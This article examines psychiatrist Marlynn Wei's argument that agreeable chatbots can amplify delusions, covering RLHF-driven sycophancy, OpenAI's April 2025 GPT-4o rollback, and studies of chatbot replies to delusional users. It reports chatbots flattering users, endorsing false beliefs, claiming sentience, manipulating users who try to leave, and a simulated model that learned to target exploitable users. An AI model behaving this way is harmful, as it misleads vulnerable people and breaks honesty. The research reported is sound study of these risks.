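# Marlynn Wei on how agreeable chatbots can reinforce delusions

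## Training for approval and the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist in New York City, argues that chatbots built to hold people's attention and agree with them can confirm a false belief that a clinician would test. Chatbots also cannot verify reality beyond what they find online, so Wei argues that they and their users can enter a feedback loop that may amplify delusions.

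Wei has degrees in law and medicine. UX Magazine's contributor page, *Marlynn Wei*, lists Yale Law School, Yale School of Medicine and a psychiatry residency at Harvard Medical School's MGH/McLean program. Wei's practice offers psychotherapy to adults and professionals, and Wei writes about AI and mental health, including for *Psychology Today*. On 18 November 2025, Wei testified about chatbots before a subcommittee of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee. The written statement, *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.* (2025), makes the claim above.

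A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear contrary evidence and that their culture does not explain. Reality testing means checking, alone or with someone else's help, whether a belief fits the outside world. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when the facts do not warrant it, so confirming a correct sum does not count.

"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The word "psychosis" may be too broad, since it usually also covers hallucinations and disordered thinking. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart (2025, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*) that these cases mostly involve delusions. Wei also says the term is not clinical, and leaves open whether chatbots can cause delusions or only contribute to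 them in people already at risk.

Wei's testimony describes sycophancy as a trait of chatbots but does not explain how training produces it. Machine-learning researchers and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have offered that explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

### How agreement earns reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained on a very large body of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good replies. After that, in preference training, they adjust the model to produce replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly.

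Training for approval starts with human judgments. A rater compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, or a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply. People can't judge every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the judgments. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score. In a widely used version, the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its predictions match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

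Then the chatbot goes back into training. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal, and a company can combine several.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), any flattery the model learns comes from the ratings, since no step of the training asks for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. When a prompt contains a false belief, some of the model's possible replies endorse the belief and others correct it. In the idealized case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If an agreeing reply gets a reward one point higher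 than a correcting one, its odds against the correction grow 2.7-fold at β = 1 and 7.4-fold at β = 2. A modest preference for agreement in the ratings can therefore cause a large change in behavior. With weak training, the direction of the change depends on which group of replies gets the higher average reward. The effect almost disappears where the original model would almost always have corrected the belief, because there are hardly any agreeing replies to promote.

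Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a falsehood. A rater may find the agreeing reply more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing reply is true. The researchers conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. This is the case to worry about for Wei's subject, since a person with a delusion who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own prompt.

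*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of real ratings from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared and had a language model label each pair for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then calculated which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favor, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

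The same researchers also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts to make it as convincing as possible. Training against this preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

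Later work has supported this account but narrowed it. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and, as the theory predicts, rarer on the rest.

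In a paper from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human ratings. Preferred replies were more agreeable than rejected ones only by small margins: 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right. These results are hard to reconcile with a general human taste for flattery. But when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, the margin in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users of the platform, so its larger margin fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the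 collections also differ in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that factors other than human ratings can push models toward agreement. Automated judges told to favor values such as empathy or social harmony moved one small model about three points further toward inappropriate agreement than judges told to play those values down. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question added about seven points across 14 models.

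In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested this idea in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training a small open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do, including drug use and violence. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model learned to identify those users from cues in their messages and gave everyone else proper advice. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training on clicks can produce this behavior but doesn't measure how often it does.

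Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their picture of reality, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more skeptical Claude. In a separate test on artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's standard preference models neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged replies of this kind. On this evidence, raw user ratings are a riskier training signal than a preference model that also learns from other judgments.

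### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been running in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times. Another update began reaching users on 24 April 2025 and had reached all of them by the next day, and complaints started immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the chatbot told people they were geniuses, and that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea "has potential." OpenAI itself wrote that the update validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

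Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial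 alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how weights can do this while the replies stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the total reward is a weighted average of quality and user approval. An honest reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on quality and 0.9 on approval.

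| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Training favors honesty when the weight is below about 0.43 and flattery when it is above, even though the raters' judgments stay the same. OpenAI's posts do not give its actual weights.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. The A/B tests could hardly have caught the fault, since they measured the same user approval that the training had overweighted. The tests OpenAI required before release did not include one for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

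OpenAI says that expert testers found the model's behavior "slightly" off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, heard from employees that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up an internal Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because its numbers were favorable, despite the unfavorable impressions, a decision it described in its May post as "the wrong call."

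OpenAI promised to treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its April post, the company had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and to let users choose among several personalities. It made further changes to ChatGPT later in 2025, some aimed directly at delusions.

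The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version. If the thumbs signal was new in April, according to the May post, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. GPT-4o remained available to some ChatGPT users into the following year, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set its retirement for 13 February 2026.

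### Approval and time spent

Training for approval is easily confused with engagement optimization, which means designing a product to increase how often and how long people use it. Approval is a judgment on a reply or a conversation, and it doesn't always accompany heavy use. A user may give a thumbs-up to a short answer and close the window, or may stay up half the night arguing with a chatbot they find infuriating. A company can train a model on approval ratings without training it on minutes of use.

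OpenAI's account of the April update mentions approval ratings as a training signal but does not mention time spent. In its August 2025 post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

Return visits did play a part in April, but at a different stage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. The one OpenAI released stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing a finished model partly on return visits is a form of engagement optimization, even if no reward signal in training counted them. It is much less precise than training, which adjusts a model repeatedly, because it only picks among a few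 candidates. In her testimony, Wei objects both to excessive agreement and to design that aims purely at engagement. The April episode is good evidence that training on approval can produce excessive agreement. It is weaker evidence about designing for engagement, because it shows that a company considered return rates when choosing a release, but not whether a model chosen without them would have flattered users any less.

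## Wei's argument, from the first articles to Congress

The earliest of Wei's own articles that the testimony cites is "Can AI Be Your Therapist? New Research Reveals Major Risks", which appeared in *Psychology Today* on 31 May 2025, about a month after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'" followed on 21 July. Wei then published "Hidden Mental Health Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots" on 6 September, "The Dark Side of AI Companions: Emotional Manipulation" on 21 September and "New Studies Reveal Mental Health Blindspots of AI Chatbots" on 20 October.

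In the testimony, Wei cites the July article for the description of AI psychosis, the 21 September article for the section on manipulation, and the other three to support the way the risks are grouped. Wei cites a 28 July preprint by Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues for the feedback loop. They call it "technological folie à deux", after an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the technological version, a person and a chatbot confirm each other's false belief.

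At the hearing on 18 November, Wei appeared with John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. According to Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, members asked mostly about children, suicide and privacy. Delusions came up chiefly in a short exchange between Wei and the subcommittee's vice chair, Mr. Balderson. Wei has also discussed delusions in two interviews, HuffPost's *'AI Psychosis' Is A Real Problem* and PBS's *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*.

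### From engagement to conviction

Taken together, the testimony, the hearing and the interviews form a sequential argument, though Wei does not set it out in steps. Companies build chatbots to hold attention. The chatbot mirrors the user's language and validates what the user says, but it can't check any of it against the user's actual circumstances. The user becomes more certain and keeps coming back, and the belief grows.

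In an invented example, a man notices that his phone reads 11:11, then on another day 4:44, and then he gets a receipt for $11.11. He asks a chatbot whether someone is trying to reach him. It replies that he is unusually perceptive, that repeated numbers often appear at moments of awakening, and that he should ask himself what the message is. That last suggestion assumes there is a message, so he has to make one up to follow it.

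A clinician might ask how often he looks at his phone and sees an ordinary time, such as 10:52. This tests the belief, because people remember the striking times and forget the rest. Someone who is awake from 7 a.m. to midnight and checks a twelve-hour clock 100 times a day, at random moments, will see a time made of one repeated digit about five times a week by chance. The clinician would also want to know when this began, whether he thinks the numbers tell him to do anything, whether the belief is common in his culture, and how he is sleeping. Katelynn Garry, a counselor whom HuffPost interviewed alongside Wei, lists sleep deprivation among the triggers of psychosis. The clinician can ask all of this without telling him he is wrong.

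Wei states the first link, about engagement, directly. Many chatbots and companions, Wei told PBS, are "specifically designed for user engagement and satisfaction." In the testimony, Wei adds a commercial reason, though only for chatbots that offer mental health support. People often abandon digital treatments within the first week, so developers have an incentive to make a chatbot "sticky". At the hearing, Wei also called chatbots in general "sticky", saying they are "built to really befriend you" in a way that Siri is not.

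It is less clear whether Wei thinks chatbots agree because they are designed for engagement. The nearest statement is the HuffPost reporter's paraphrase, in which AI "is based on user-engagement and is taught to validate inputs." The reporter mentions both without saying that one causes the other. "Taught" is as close as Wei comes to describing how training produces agreement, and it is the reporter's word. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this point, however, since training on approval can produce flattery by itself.

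Wei also makes the second link, although the testimony treats mirroring and validation as separate problems. A chatbot that mirrors a person's tone can feel friendly, safe and even self-aware, which explains why people become attached to it. Validation explains why false beliefs go unchallenged. Wei writes that chatbots give little pushback and sometimes overcorrect when a user challenges them. If the man with the numbers says that it may all be coincidence, the chatbot may drop the idea of an awakening and agree that it's coincidence. Because its agreement follows his mood, he can't learn anything about the numbers from it.

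Wei makes the third claim, that a chatbot cannot check the user's world, in both the written testimony and the hearing. Asked about misinformation at the hearing, Wei said that AI "won't be able to itself know what's real or not", and called this a problem "embedded within the technology itself" that companies were trying to work on. In the written testimony, Wei makes a narrower claim that allows for what chatbots can find online. That helps little in the invented case, where a web search would find plenty of pages on the meaning of 11:11 but no record of how often the man saw 10:52. A text chatbot also misses the facial expressions, eye contact, speech patterns and body movements that Wei says help a clinician recognize a serious condition.

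A therapist in an office can't see the man's phone history either. Much of the therapist's advantage comes from asking about it, and Wei makes this point separately, telling the subcommittee that general-purpose chatbots "ask too few questions about context compared to therapists". The chatbot's lack of access is built into the technology, but a developer could train it to ask about the ordinary times. Even then, it could not notice that the man looks exhausted, and it would have only his word for the answer, whereas a clinician may be able to speak to his sister.

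Wei states only the first half of the fourth link, that sycophancy can increase users' "conviction that they are right." A calculation, which is not Wei's, shows how this could happen to a sensible person. Suppose the man first gives the message theory a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot, like a frank friend, would agree with a true idea three times as often as with a false one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, each agreement then triples his odds. Three agreements bring them to 27 to 9, or a 75% chance. But suppose the chatbot in fact agrees with 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones. Three agreements should then move him only from 10% to about 12%, and even that overstates the evidence, because three replies from one model to one story are not independent opinions.

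The man's arithmetic is sound, but he has misjudged how strong the chatbot's agreement is as evidence. This fits Wei's remark in the opening statement that the risks may be higher for people who don't know AI and its limits well, and for those who are vulnerable or isolated. This explanation applies best to someone who is still unsure. A person with a settled delusion already believes it despite the evidence, and may not need a chatbot's help to stay certain.

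The other half of the chain, that the user comes back because the chatbot confirms the belief, has to be inferred. Wei's closest example is a woman in her early twenties who said that ChatGPT understood her better than her friends did. She spent hours talking to it over the next few weeks, until she realized on her own that it couldn't offer the depth of a human connection. She was looking for comfort rather than confirmation of a false belief. A PBS reporter paraphrases Wei as comparing emotional reliance on chatbots to an addiction, but that comparison also concerns attachment.

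At the hearing, Wei described one effect that would strengthen the loop. Some people become attached to a chatbot and then withdraw from family and friends, though Wei said it was unclear how often this happens. Wei presented this as a social harm and did not connect it to delusions. But family and friends are the people most likely to tell the man that he is always looking at his phone, and without them he loses much of his everyday reality testing.

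The last step in Wei's argument is that the belief grows. In the testimony, Wei says only that the loop "potentially amplifies delusional thinking". In the HuffPost interview, Wei says that people first use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT to validate their views, "but then it spins off and amplifies". This suggests that the chatbot does more than repeatedly agree. In the invented case, the man mentioned only the numbers, and the chatbot added the idea of an awakening. Wei also warns in the testimony that chatbots present false information with confidence and grow less consistent over long conversations. Torous told the subcommittee that in reports of harm after days or weeks of conversation, the chatbot itself seems to get confused and its guardrails disappear.

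### Themes and categories

Wei lists three "emerging themes" in these episodes. In grandiose delusions, people believe that they have discovered a special truth or power through AI. In religious or spiritual delusions, they attribute God-like powers to the AI. In erotomanic delusions, they become best friends with it or fall in love with it. Wei gave Balderson much the same list, but said that in the grandiose cases the chatbot takes the lead by telling users that they have discovered something really important. The man with the numbers could develop a grandiose delusion if he decides that he is the chosen recipient, or a religious one if he decides that the chatbot is the sender.

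The testimony defines the romantic theme too loosely. Falling in love with a chatbot isn't in itself a false belief, and a person can be fond of an AI companion while knowing that it is software. The attachment becomes delusional if the person is convinced, against clear evidence, of something untrue, such as that a secret human lover is writing the replies.

The list also leaves out persecutory delusions, in which people believe that others are watching or plotting against them. Earlier in the same hearing, the full committee's chairman, Mr. Guthrie, had described a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with an agreeable chatbot. Guthrie said the chatbot may have fueled the man's delusions of being under surveillance. Wei's mechanism would apply equally to such a belief, because an agreeable chatbot can endorse a fear as readily as a hope, and a frightened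 person may be even less willing to consult the people around them.

Wei's categories of risk changed between the written and the spoken statements. The written testimony has three: emotional and relational, clinical and safety, and systemic and ethical. Sycophancy falls in the first, next to loneliness and emotional dependence, while the amplification of delusions falls in the second, next to failures to recognize a crisis. A reader has to connect the cause in one category with the effect in another. In the opening statement, as Rev transcribes it, Wei named four areas:

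- emotional, relational and attachment risks
- reality testing risks
- crisis management risks
- systemic risks, such as bias, confidentiality and privacy

Wei did not say exactly which problems belong under reality testing. But the statement moves from flattery to false information and then to chatbots being "not equipped to anchor users in reality", which suggests that all three belong there. The spoken version suits the argument better because it treats agreement and the inability to check facts as parts of one problem. It also separates a slow process from an emergency, since a chatbot could handle every mention of suicide correctly and still spend a month helping someone build a delusional theory about numbers.

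### Benefits, companies and the question of cause

Wei also credits general-purpose chatbots with giving people affordable information about mental health, a nonjudgmental place to reflect, coping strategies, journaling prompts and referrals to care. Companion chatbots can ease loneliness at first, and Wei calls the early research on clinically tested therapy chatbots promising. When a member of Congress asked about Wei's own use, Wei described using general-purpose chatbots for research, a few minutes at a time, and often checking their facts.

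Wei told the subcommittee that chatbots are appealing because of their availability, accessibility, agreeableness and anonymity, and that the same qualities make them "a double-edged sword for mental health." Someone too ashamed to tell a friend about a strange idea may tell a chatbot because it won't recoil. This could be a first step toward help or toward a firmer delusion, depending largely on how the chatbot responds.

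Wei told Balderson that AI companions seem the riskiest products because they tend to be more sycophantic and can manipulate users who try to leave. But the HuffPost remark about beliefs that spin off concerns general-purpose models like ChatGPT. The two statements are compatible if people use general-purpose chatbots as companions, and Wei warned in the testimony that immersive use of this kind raises the risk.

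Wei was mild about the companies' conduct. According to Rev's transcript, Wei called OpenAI's new limits on what teenagers can discuss with ChatGPT "very protective and helpful", and complained more about missing information than about bad faith, saying "right now we're flying blind in a lot of these areas". When Mr. Palmer of Alabama asked about a platform's liability if a chatbot encouraged violence, Wei answered that some states might extend product liability to chatbots. A claim that a company had failed to intervene could depend on whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable.

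Wei did not mention the April 2025 rollback in the written testimony or at the hearing. King made the hearing's only remark about OpenAI reducing sycophancy, saying that the company had tried to do so in the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and that many users had objected.

Wei is most cautious about whether chatbots cause delusions, and left that question open both in the testimony and at the hearing, telling Balderson that chatbots might only be "fanning the flames of psychosis" that was already there. If chatbots only worsen existing illness, the people in danger are mainly those with a history of psychosis or a high risk of it. If chatbots can also start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, many more people are in danger.

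Wei's wording passes over a third possibility, that a person who is becoming psychotic anyway may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, and the chatbot may then feature in a delusion that would have been just as severe without it. Psychiatrists have long seen patients whose delusions involve radio or television, which broadcast the same programs to everyone and don't respond to what a patient believes. A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not how the person would have fared without the chatbot. Wei also told Balderson that, in most cases, nobody outside the companies knows how common these episodes are, although some platforms have released internal data.

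## The evidence Wei cited and what later studies found

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the early steps in Wei's argument, testing how much chatbots agree with users and how agreement affects users' confidence. The evidence on the later steps, where a false belief hardens or a delusion gets worse, is mostly simulations, case reports, medical records and chat logs.

### Agreement and conviction

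Wei's testimony cites a finding that chatbots affirm users "50% more than humans" do. The finding comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with advice from professional columnists and popular Reddit commenters. GPT-4o then labeled each reply by whether it explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

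The figure is a gap in percentage points, though it sounds like a ratio. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 87% on average, a difference of 48 points. A rate 50% higher than people's would have been only about 59%. The models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, so a reader who takes Wei's number as a ratio will underestimate the difference.

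But these percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, people explicitly endorsed the user in 12% of theirs, and the models did so in 11 to 40%. The models differed more consistently from people in how rarely they disagreed. They explicitly declined to endorse the user in only 2 to 7% of replies, compared with 19% for people, which is close to Wei's complaint that chatbots give little pushback.

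Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On a third set, made up of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for Alibaba's Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek's model. The GPT-4o version in these tests dates from November 2024, so OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made the model more flattering, can't explain its results.

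Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments on 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a modified GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, and their ratings of how likely they were to use it again were 13% higher. Wei never quite says that people return to a chatbot because it confirms their beliefs. This result supports that unstated step in the argument, although the researchers measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

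The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the one-point gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. In another experiment, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but agreement swayed both groups about equally. Agreement swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective, which fits the idea that people become too certain when they mistake automatic agreement for an independent opinion.

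Still, these participants discussed quarrels in which reasonable people could take either side, and they answered the questions right after a short chat. The experiments show that agreement can shift an ordinary person's judgment, but not that months of it can produce a belief that everything else in the person's life contradicts.

### Replies to delusional statements

Wei relies on *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that chatbots fail to challenge delusions. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two prompts for each of five symptoms, and the researchers checked whether the replies followed clinical guidelines. Wei quotes an overall range of 60 to 80% for appropriate replies, but GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately to the delusion prompts only about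 45% of the time. Sixteen human therapists scored 93% across all the symptoms.

In one of the delusion prompts, the user says they are dead and wonders why everyone treats them normally. Every model asked to hear more, but none said the user was alive. Noni, a chatbot on a commercial therapy platform, sympathized with the user's difficult feelings "after passing away."

Two prompts are a weak basis for a percentage, even though the researchers repeated them after excerpts from real therapy sessions. The scoring was also crude, because a reply to this prompt could pass only if it told the user that they were probably alive. A good clinician might begin with questions, as in the case of the man who keeps seeing 11:11. But Noni's reply treated the death as a fact rather than just postponing the correction. Moore and colleagues had also given the main models a summary of good therapeutic practice,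 which improved their scores considerably, so they would probably do worse without it.

People in the early stages of a delusion may not say anything as stark as that they are dead. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested chatbots with simulated users whose statements gradually became more delusional. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the models reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at the belief. A chatbot that handles an obvious delusion well may therefore still encourage one that a user only hints at in a question.

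Newer models have done better, though unevenly. Elaine Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT for *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. GPT-5 did better than the free version most people use. According to the journal's summary, people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, which would make them less likely to have GPT-5.

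*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, includes graders' comments on the conversations. GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told one user to "stay with me." One grader noted that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided such claims. Another found a GPT-5 reply that redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, so a test that checks only for a warning would pass it.

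### Goodbyes and feedback loops

Wei also warns that AI companions can manipulate users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. In 37% of the 1,200 goodbyes, the companion used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret it had yet to share. The audit doesn't establish whether the companies planned these replies or the models learned them from fiction and role play.

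In experiments with 3,300 US adults, tactics to keep users from leaving increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably small, since most people write little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed because they were curious or angry, and the tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app. Flattery works differently, since users like it. The study supports Wei's point that some products keep people from leaving, but it didn't measure anyone's beliefs, and it covered AI companions rather than general-purpose chatbots.

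Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how a chatbot and a user could strengthen a belief together. A chatbot tends to validate what the user says, and it adapts to everything already in the conversation. The user gives more weight to replies that fit what they already think. Each validating reply prompts a more confident message from the user, which the chatbot then adapts to. Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one" and expect it to be worst for people who are isolated or whose reality testing is already impaired. They also simulated such exchanges.

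A simulation can show that a loop is possible and which conditions would make it grow. In an invented example, the man's certainty about the numbers and the chatbot's encouragement are both measured on a 100-point scale. Each extra point of certainty in his message draws 0.8 points more encouragement, and each point of encouragement adds 0.5 points to his certainty. If a striking coincidence raises his certainty by 10 points, the next round adds 4 more, the round after that adds 1.6, and the total increase levels off at just under 17. But if each point of encouragement added 1.5 points to his certainty, every increase would be a fifth larger than the one before, until he was completely certain.

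Researchers can measure how a chatbot responds in this loop by sending it messages. In a simulation, they have to assume how the user responds, and that assumption determines whether the belief levels off or keeps getting stronger. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) has the same limit. In its mathematical model, even a user who updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule can spiral. So spiraling doesn't, in principle, require mental illness or poor reasoning, but the model doesn't show how often it happens to real people.

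Real conversations show both sides contributing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, an average of more than 20,000 each. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, so they were introducing false ideas as well as agreeing with the users'. That supports Wei's remark that a belief first validated by a chatbot can then spin off. But many of the participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. Equally heavy users who stayed well might have received much the same replies.

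### Patients and medical records

The best-known cases come from journalism. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues reviewed 17 of them. Media cases tend to be dramatic, and reporters rarely have the person's full medical history. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what condition, if any, most of the people in these cases had.

Case reports by clinicians give more detail, which often makes the cause less clear. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. A chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy. She was also taking an antidepressant and a stimulant, and stimulants can trigger psychosis. Her doctors paused the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics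 before she improved. Her recovery therefore can't show which of these changes mattered or how much the chatbot had contributed to her delusion.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode to drugs. The San Francisco patient also had rapid, pressured speech and racing ideas, which are typical of mania. Manic people may sleep little, talk constantly and feel that they have had a great insight, so a night of frantic messages to a chatbot could be a symptom of the illness. But a chatbot can still worsen an illness it didn't cause, for example by persuading a manic patient to ignore a doctor.

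Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 in the medical records of 53,974 patients of a Danish psychiatric service. They looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, which appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes of 38 of these patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot, which in 11 cases mainly involved delusions. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

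The 38 patients don't show how common the problem is, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says he suspects that many more cases went undetected. He concedes that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff, and the researchers say that the study doesn't document a direct causal link. Even so, he thinks the evidence is enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as advice to patients, who lose little by being cautious, but such advice requires less proof than a causal claim.

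For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 young adults in the United States. Those at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they were more likely to use it very heavily, to want emotional support from it and to treat it as a friend, therapist or partner. They also reported far more delusion-like experiences with it. Because Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, the results fit three explanations: risk may lead to heavy use, heavy use may increase symptoms, or each may increase the other. Measuring both symptoms and chatbot use repeatedly over time would help to separate them.

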